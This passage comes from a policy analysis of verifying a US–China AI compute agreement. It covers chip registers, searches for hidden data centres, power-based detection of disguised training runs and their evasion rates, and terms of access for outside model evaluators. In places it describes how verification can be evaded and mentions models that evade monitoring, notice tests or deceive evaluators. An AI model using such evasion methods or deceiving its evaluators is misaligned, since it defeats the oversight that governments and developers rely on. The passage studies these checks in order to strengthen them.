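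Splitting a run between companies is harder to prevent. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But if a treaty relied on this test alone, one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another could add 30%, bringing the total to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP without either having to notify anyone. As with a cap, the second company has to count the first one's compute, so a treaty should require developers to pass on the total whenever they sell or publish a model.

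Late notices need a penalty, but it should be much smaller for a state that owns up than for one that waits to be caught. Otherwise a developer that misses the deadline has reason to stay quiet. In the EU, the Commission can classify an undeclared model as a systemic risk by its own decision and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Between states, a late but voluntary notice could lead to extra reports for a year, while a concealed run would count as a violation even if it stayed under the cap. If a developer realises during a run that it will cross the monitored threshold, it should have to stop at the threshold until the notice period has passed, so that it saves no time by starting without notice.

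The two sides can also disagree about the count even if both are honest. The EU guidelines count all operations equally, while the draft treaty counts 16-bit equivalents if that gives a higher total. For example, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 6 × 10²⁵ under the EU method. If each of those operations equals two 16-bit operations, the run would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ under the draft treaty, which would put it above a 10²⁶ threshold. The negotiators should include worked examples like this one in an annex, with the correct total for each.

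For other disputes, the draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. In five days the specimen run adds 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9% of its planned total. It could therefore safely continue while the two governments talk, but a run close to the cap should have to pause.

Notices can damage a developer commercially even if they contain no technical secrets. A rival that knew when a run would end could time its own product launch, and a trader could bet on a listed company's shares. The treaty should restrict notices to named officials, forbid those officials from passing the contents to companies or trading on them, and set a date after which a short version becomes public. The EU has a similar compromise, requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

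However the duty is worded, the other government may still react to what it learns. If there is no cap, a notice that a rival is about to train a model ten times larger than its last may persuade a government to speed up its own programme. With a cap, the same notice also shows that the rival plans to stay within the limit, so it is more likely to reassure. States that start with notification alone, because it is easier to agree on, should watch whether it slows the race or speeds it up.

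## Checking that declared chips and training runs are the real ones

A state can break a compute agreement by training on undeclared chips or by misusing declared ones. Inspectors therefore have to check whether the country has declared all its AI chips and whether the declared chips did what the operator reported. Evidence for one check is often useless for the other. Satellite images can point to a secret data centre but show almost nothing about the work inside a known one, and meters can't help at a site inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

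*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), assumes that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a violation many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take over a hundred times as long. Inspectors also have to do this without learning too much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets.

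### Accounting for every chip

| Method | What it can catch | What inspectors learn | Ready today? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory and sales records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Each chipmaker's output and customers | Yes, if the host governments order it | Chips sold before the records began |
| Serial-number register with visits | Chips that leave a declared site | The site's location, size and layout | Yes | Chips that were never on the register |
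| Location signals from the chips | Chips in the wrong region | Approximate location | No, at least two years away | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Satellite and aerial images | Large undeclared data centres | The outside of buildings | Yes, though aircraft need permission to fly | Sites below about 10,000 H100s |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Customers' power use | Yes, if utilities cooperate | Factories and mines with similar loads |
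| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Any site that people talk about | Whatever the source knows | Yes | Small sites with few staff |

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of chips a factory reports. They could then use serial numbers to follow each chip through testing, packaging and sale to a declared data centre. China's own factories would have to open their records too, or inspectors would count only the chips China imports.

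Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites. Of the chips it hasn't traced to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

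If the million missing chips were all H100-class and gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days at 40% of their peak. That is an upper bound, since the chips are probably scattered among many owners who have nothing to hide. Krueger estimates that governments could locate all but about 20,000 chips, which would require shrinking this gap fiftyfold. That may be possible, because governments can demand sales records that Epoch cannot, but nobody has tried it.

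The next step is a register. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, each country lists its AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. The sample can be small. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is missing and inspectors look for *k* of them at random, then approximately:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The operator could bring the chips back for the visit, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls at the perimeter if routine visits are too infrequent. They think states could set up such a system immediately, and that the obstacle is getting governments to let foreigners in. But the calculation only applies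 to chips on the register, and checking more serial numbers won't reveal chips that were never declared.

Chips could also report their location, which would spare governments some of the visits. A chip would answer timed signals from servers around the world. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracts the key, another machine can reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys against the most capable states. It would take at least two years to develop chips with better security, and more than another year for them to make up a large share of the world's stock.

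### Searching for undeclared sites

To find unregistered chips, governments have to look for the buildings that house them. The most useful sign is cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers of a kind rarely seen beside a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

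Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. Aircraft and drones capture more detail, but only of the outside, and a state that is hiding something can refuse them its airspace.

Electricity records can help if the utility cooperates. AI chips draw power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady 10-megawatt load therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is an AI data centre.

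Informants can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the size of a site's chillers. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work for a wide range of claims, and both have plenty of precedent. Building a large cluster takes electricians, network engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Smaller sites have fewer witnesses. Whistleblowers also take a much greater risk in countries that punish disclosure severely, so the same rules may produce less information there.

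These methods work best on sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that actively concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Verifying even a fairly high cap therefore depends partly on luck and intelligence work.

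The problem of hidden chips should ease with time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock stops growing, and they mainly have to look for chips made before the agreement began. Those chips will slowly fail or become outdated, though better algorithms will let a cheat do more with them.

### Checking what a declared cluster did

| Method | What it can catch | What inspectors learn | Ready today? | Main weakness |
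| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-running recorded work | False entries in the logs | Code, data and parameters, unless a neutral facility does the work | Inside one company, roughly; between rivals, no | Work that never entered the logs |
| Classifying work from measurements | Training on chips declared for inference | The type and timing of the work | Prototypes, mostly on single chips | Disguised or unfamiliar work |
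| Limits on links between chips | Training spread over many groups of chips | Wiring and volume of traffic | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that need little communication |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Undeclared results that leave the site | Fingerprints of files | A design only | Results that stay inside |
| Tamper-resistant processors | In principle, most violations on the chips that have them | Totals or yes-or-no answers | No | Secret backdoors and extracted keys |

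The most direct check is to re-run part of the training. During training, a developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and logs the data and settings used in between. An inspector picks one interval at random, starts from the earlier copy, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the later copy. The two may differ slightly, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. The parties would need to agree on how much difference is acceptable.

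Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If checking a false record always exposes it, the sampling formula used for missing chips also applies to records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsified 0.1% of its records, however much work the site had done. If 5% of the records were false, 60 checks would give a 95% chance of detection.

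Accurate logs can still be incomplete, so inspectors also have to check that the logged chip-hours add up to the site's total. Suppose a site runs 50,000 H100-class chips for 30 days, which gives 36 million chip-hours. The operator's logs account for 95% of them, and re-runs confirm those logs. The remaining 1.8 million chip-hours are enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak. That would be a serious gap under MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would need more than three years of such gaps to exceed the limit.

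For rival states, the difficulty is where to re-run the training. The inspector needs the developer's code, data and parameters, which the developer wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak this information, and call this "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Cryptographers have also worked on ways to prove that a training run happened as stated, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these as still requiring research.

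A much cruder method, described by AI Frontiers, is to have inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the hardware by hand. The article compares hiding an unapproved run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That is plausible for a run on tens of thousands of chips, which a whole team has to plan and maintain, but less convincing for a run on a small share of a busy cluster. The inspectors would also learn a great deal that would be valuable to companies in their own country.

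### Recognising training from outside the chip

Several researchers have tested whether an inspector could recognise training without seeing any code. Unlike inference, training updates the model's parameters, and each update briefly changes the load on the chip and therefore the current it draws.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature. Their data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. Their classifier was about 98% accurate overall, but caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. The operator controls the software that reads these measurements, so could replace them with a recording of innocent work.

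Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. This detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to look for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

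These classifiers have to learn what forbidden work looks like, so they may miss a new way of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson instead recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it ran only permitted work, and trained a model to flag anything that looked different. In a day of test recordings, the model caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

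That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable at scale. If 50,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 5,700 an hour. They would have to pool the signals and respond only to patterns across many chips. Kimpson did not test this approach. The experiment used one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip. A commercial data centre serves many models to customers whose demands change by the minute, and inspectors would have to record every permitted kind of work in advance.

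Kimpson also found that the method can fail unnoticed if the chip is training while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work. The monitor then treats training as permitted and doesn't flag it later. Inspectors should therefore witness the recordings, repeat them on several days, and regularly test the monitor with their own training runs. These test runs must resemble well-disguised training, because a faulty monitor may still flag obvious training. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake.

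Metering a whole building's power supply would be much easier than installing a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to follow this rhythm even when its speed drifts. With as few as two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

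They tried eight disguises, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, a developer using the disguise needed about two to three and a half times as much compute to train an equally good model. Under a compute cap, this is nearly as useful as detection, because a cheating developer has to find the extra chip-hours. But the power data came from a simulation, and no one has yet shown the same result in a real data centre. Other machines with a regular cycle could also set off false alarms.

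Power is a much worse guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how many extra operations an operator could perform without using more energy than its declared work might explain. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On A100 chips, their worst-case bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The bound can exceed full capacity because hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule they measured hid at least 41% of capacity.

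The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example can perform at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If the A100 results carried over, an operator could hide about 10²⁵ of those operations behind declared work. A power meter alone would therefore add little beyond the chip count, but meters and re-running declared work are much more useful together than apart. With more restrictions on the operator, including inspectors who can re-run the work, the bound on hidden operations would fall to 5.9% of the total, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴.

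### Wires, fingerprints and sealed processors

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak would take over six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴. Groups of this size could therefore help enforce a high cap, but MIRI's lower cap would require much smaller ones.

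Cankaya and colleagues propose instead to monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Their device computes a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. The inspector can later select some fingerprints and require the operator to bring the original data to a neutral facility, where staff repeat the work and check that the results match. The operator can read every message the device sends to the inspector and confirm that it contains only fingerprints. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic in which an operator could hide a message.

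No one has built it, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. It would make the finished model difficult to get out of the building, which matters less if the operator is happy to use the model there. It wouldn't stop a secret training run.

Most remaining hopes rest on tamper-resistant hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed case. Opening the case might destroy the chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. The inspector would learn little beyond whether the chip had followed the rules.

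Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version, added to existing chips, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists tamper-detecting power and network meters as possible additions to existing machines. It is hard to give a date for mechanisms built into new chips, because the Board's experts disagreed about whether rivals could ever rely on them. Proposals to require every party's cryptographic approval before a large run can start are even further away, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype.

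### Adding up imperfect methods

None of these methods is reliable by itself, so proposals combine them. Suppose six methods each have a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, and suppose they are independent, meaning that whether one fails has no bearing on the others. The violation escapes only if all six fail:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

This result is encouraging because, in the simple cheating game described earlier, a chance of detection above one half made cheating the worse choice, provided the other side responded quickly.

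The methods are not independent. Satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records all depend on the building's size, cooling and power use, so a site small enough to escape one will usually escape the others. If those three always succeed or fail together, there are effectively four methods instead of six, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

A blind spot that affects all six is worse. Let *s* be the chance that the violator has found a hiding place or a disguise that defeats every method at once. To keep each method's overall success rate at 30%, assume that it works more often in the remaining cases, with a probability of 0.3 ÷ (1 − *s*). Then:

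chance of detection = (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − 0.3 ÷ (1 − *s*))⁶]

| Chance of a shared blind spot | Each method's success rate otherwise | Chance that at least one of six succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 88% |
| 25% | 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

Each method catches 30% of violations on average in every row, so testing methods one at a time would not reveal the difference between rows. Detection can never exceed 1 − *s*, however many similar methods the parties add. With a blind spot of 50%, a seventh method of the same kind raises total detection by about a tenth of a percentage point. A seventh method that catches 30% of violations regardless of the blind spot, perhaps a well-protected whistleblower programme, raises it from 50% to 65%. Negotiators with a limited budget should therefore fund different kinds of evidence before better satellites.

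Checks at declared sites can also fail from a single cause. If inspectors calibrate a current probe, a power meter and a telemetry classifier on the same false recording of permitted work, all three may miss prohibited work. A backdoor in one widely used secure processor could likewise disable the checks on every chip that contains that processor.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of six independent methods raises a false alarm about an honest country in 5% of years, at least one will do so in 26% of years. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an anomaly starts an inquiry but is not a finding of guilt. An agreement needs a similar rule, because otherwise these false alarms will cause a diplomatic crisis about every four years.

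### What changes when the object is a computation

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage and repair sites. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the declared list. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its front end so they could count the warheads. If the host said a covered object wasn't a warhead, inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it wasn't nuclear.

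Because inspectors chose missiles at random, even a few visits had a good chance of exposing cheating. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors who checked ten random missiles over a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

A compute agreement could borrow the identifiers, short-notice visits and random selection from nuclear arms inspections. But unlike a warhead, which is still on its missile when inspectors arrive, a finished computation leaves nothing on the chip. Inspectors therefore need a continuous record from cameras, meters or logs, and some assurance that nobody has altered it.

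The world also has more than 20 million AI chips, compared with the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side. Chips are mostly used for lawful work, whereas a missile has only one purpose. The IAEA is a closer model in this respect, because it checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes don't divert the material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI inspectors might learn from each of the agency's methods. But an IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, while no measurement of an idle chip shows what it computed last week.

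Secrecy is also harder to preserve than in warhead inspections. Inspectors only have to count warheads, which they can do with the covers on. A digital fingerprint likewise keeps a log's contents secret, but it doesn't show whether the logged work was legal, so a person or a trusted machine eventually has to examine the contents.

### What states could check soon

Baker's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and concludes that states can't confidently verify rules on large-scale AI until there is significant progress on unsolved research problems. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful because they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. These views are compatible, since states could verify a fair amount soon if they let inspectors in, but rather little otherwise.

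A register of new chips requires only factory records and the consent of a few governments, not new technology. Inspectors could count the chips at declared data centres, and satellites could reveal most large undeclared sites. Inspectors could use the chip count and electricity meter readings to check whether a notified training run was physically possible at the stated site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that companies renting out computing power check that a developer has given notice before granting it access to a large cluster, and considers this technically feasible.

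A ban on using particular chips is even easier to verify. If inspectors are unsure what a cluster is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch it off and that inspectors check continuously that it stays off. A cluster that is switched off draws almost no power, and no one has to read its code. Shutting down a cluster is expensive for a company with customers, but inspectors can fall back on it when more sophisticated methods fail.

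States could probably verify a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP per model at declared sites, if resident inspectors could read the logs, question staff and have part of the work re-run. The remaining risk would come mostly from hidden clusters of tens of thousands of chips. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to verify, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in about a month, and a site that small looks much like any other commercial building.

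Other provisions depend on hardware that is not ready yet. A government that refuses resident inspectors cannot yet prove remotely that its data centres are only running inference. It also cannot yet prove how much computing it used for post-training without opening its records, or show that every chip would block an unapproved run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the first sealed processors for such checks could be in place two to three years after a serious programme begins. If Washington and Beijing want a cap with few foreign inspectors, they need to start that work well before they sign.

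## Agreeing on access for evaluators

Counting chips and operations can show that a model stayed under a compute cap, but evaluators have to test the model to learn whether it can evade its developer's monitoring or help someone make a pathogen. Suppose a treaty monitors training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer uses half that much to train a model, mostly on virology, that gives better laboratory advice than much larger models. The model would fall below the threshold, but testing could reveal the danger. If tests found no dangerous abilities in a 10²⁶ FLOP model that mainly translates documents, inspectors could supervise it less closely.

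A strict threshold applies whatever the tests find, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let audits decide whether a large run may continue. Evaluators can justify stopping a run by finding one dangerous ability, but to permit a run they have to show that no such ability exists, which is difficult to establish by testing.

### What evaluators may touch

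| Access | What it can reveal | What the developer risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Abilities the model shows when a tester asks | Some copying through distillation |
| Outputs without safeguards, with the model's written reasoning | Abilities that refusals hide, and signs that the model noticed the test | Dangerous answers and better material for distillation |
| Activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it works) | Knowledge or reasoning missing from the answer | Clues to the model's design |
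| Weights | Abilities that a little extra training brings out | Theft of the whole model |
| Training records | Rewards for deception, or test questions in the training data | The training recipe |
| Staff | Incidents and doubts that no report mentions | Plans and trade secrets |

Evaluators don't have to gain access in the order the table lists it. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access only to outputs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it had online access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, by contrast, METR (2025) relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

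Evaluators can use a model's weights without having a copy of them. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and run the extra training or record the activations that the evaluators request. A treaty should therefore list the operations that evaluators may order, because a developer can accept that more easily than handing over the weights.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

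The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would see more than METR did in either of these reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times, they would get offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

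Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, checking whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of the company's own tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

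In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which staff its members can speak to. Still, Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and copies saved during training, much more than METR got in June.

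Too little time can limit an evaluation as much as restricted access does. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details. A treaty that gave evaluators only a week with "all training records" would therefore give them little usable access.

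### Timing, testers, reports and the power to stop

Testing just before release is too late, because the developer's own staff and agents may have been using the model for months. A January 2025 note in METR's *Updates* calls pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. The treaty can avoid this problem by requiring a test at each doubling of training compute and another before the developer uses the model internally. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the specimen notice would reach an eighth of its total compute on day 7, a quarter on day 14 and half on day 29, and finish on day 58. Evaluators can test a saved copy while training continues, as long as they report on each test before the run passes the next test point. They would have about a week for the test at an eighth and a month for the test at the halfway mark.

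Anthropic says evaluators should understand frontier models, hold no shares in the company they examine and not depend on it for money. These conditions are hard to meet, even for Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and which Anthropic pays directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Under a treaty, developers could pay into a common fund and an inspectorate could assign the testers. A developer should be able to object to a tester with a conflict of interest, but not to keep objecting until it gets a friendly team. Testers would also need a cooling-off period before joining a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded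 assessments* already includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Publication terms vary just as widely. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the new pilot, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI refused. That last right is worth copying. The evaluators could send a full report to the joint inspectorate and a short one to the other governments. The short report would give the model's code number, the tests, the result and anything the developer wouldn't let the evaluators examine. If it leaves out the refusals, a report of no problems may only mean that the evaluators weren't allowed to look.

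Deciding which result should stop training is harder. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other confidential data, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to poor access. If a treaty had required training to stop at that threshold, Anthropic would have kept training while a cautious inspector ordered a halt.

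The clause therefore has to specify whose judgement counts and how sure that person must be. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Righetti would look for tests that plainly prove danger, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide evidence of safety. Governments are more likely to accept a halt based on proof of danger, but a randomised trial could take longer than the training run. A compromise would pause the run for 30 days when the evaluators can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and leave any decision on a longer halt to a technical panel that both sides appoint.

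### What the EU, the institutes and China can already examine

The European Commission has the strongest legal right to test a model. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as one that hides a model. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. But the Act grants access only on request, not a permanent presence at the developer, and the Commission's small staff will limit how often it asks.

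Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States have more testing experience but less power. They work by voluntary agreement, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits this work with concrete improvements to the company's systems. The American institute is short of money, however. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts its annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one.

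China's regulators have legal powers that the American institute lacks. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies may have to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. But these duties apply only to public services, so they may not cover models used only internally or the publication of weights. No binding rule gives an outside evaluator continuing access during training. A nonbinding Chinese framework recommends that developers validate safety during training and lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk.

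China also has no central institute for testing frontier models. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as divided among the internet regulator, several ministries and other bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has a single body with both the capacity to test models and authority over national security. Each government has to decide which office would produce test results before the two can exchange them.

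### Testing a rival's models without taking its secrets

An American evaluator inside a Chinese developer, or a Chinese one inside OpenAI, could learn the developer's training methods, find weaknesses to exploit later or help steal the weights. Testing can also be dangerous, because a model without safeguards may answer correctly when a tester asks how to make a pathogen more contagious. Trump, who believes the United States is well ahead, said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

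Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the United States can test the finished models without asking. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved neither company. China can't do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Mutual access to finished models would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States, and American negotiators would probably want Chinese training records in return.

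The least intrusive arrangement is for each country to test its own developers' models under a common protocol. This keeps foreign inspectors out of developers' facilities, but each government has to trust the other's testers. Country A could check the competence of country B's testers by sending them a small model that it had secretly trained to have a few harmless but unusual abilities, and asking them to find those abilities. If they missed most of them, A would know not to rely on their reports. But testers who passed could still lie about their own country's models.

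Neutral testers have less reason to lie. Amodei has suggested that a global standards body might test models before release for cyber and biological risks, though he thinks this would be harder to agree on than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. Neutral testers would be hard to find. Most of the states that Scholefield and colleagues list as having safety institutes are American allies, and Singapore might be the easiest for both sides to accept. A neutral body also becomes a target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An international body could send fewer people by leaving sealed test equipment at each site. Uppsala University (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as rival states that inspect each other.

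The two governments could also write the tests together and keep the detailed results private, telling each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people from the AI safety field to rate topics for talks with China. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, and neither was joint testing. But biological, chemical and nuclear threats from AI models, and biosecurity controls on models, ranked near the top once Kimmel combined feasibility with value. It is safest to begin with harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones, because each side would learn from questions about the dangerous tasks what the other knows about weapons. Each side should also keep half the questions sealed until the day of the test, so that nobody can train a model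 on them.

Secure rooms would let foreign testers examine the model on site. The host provides a machine with no outside connection, the visitors bring their questions, and only a short form leaves the room. A form with 20 yes-or-no answers carries 20 bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a model. Visitors can still remember what they see, so the host might hide the model's answers and let an agreed program score them. The visitors also need proof that the host hasn't swapped in a tamer model. They can compare a fingerprint of the weights with the one in the training run's closing report.

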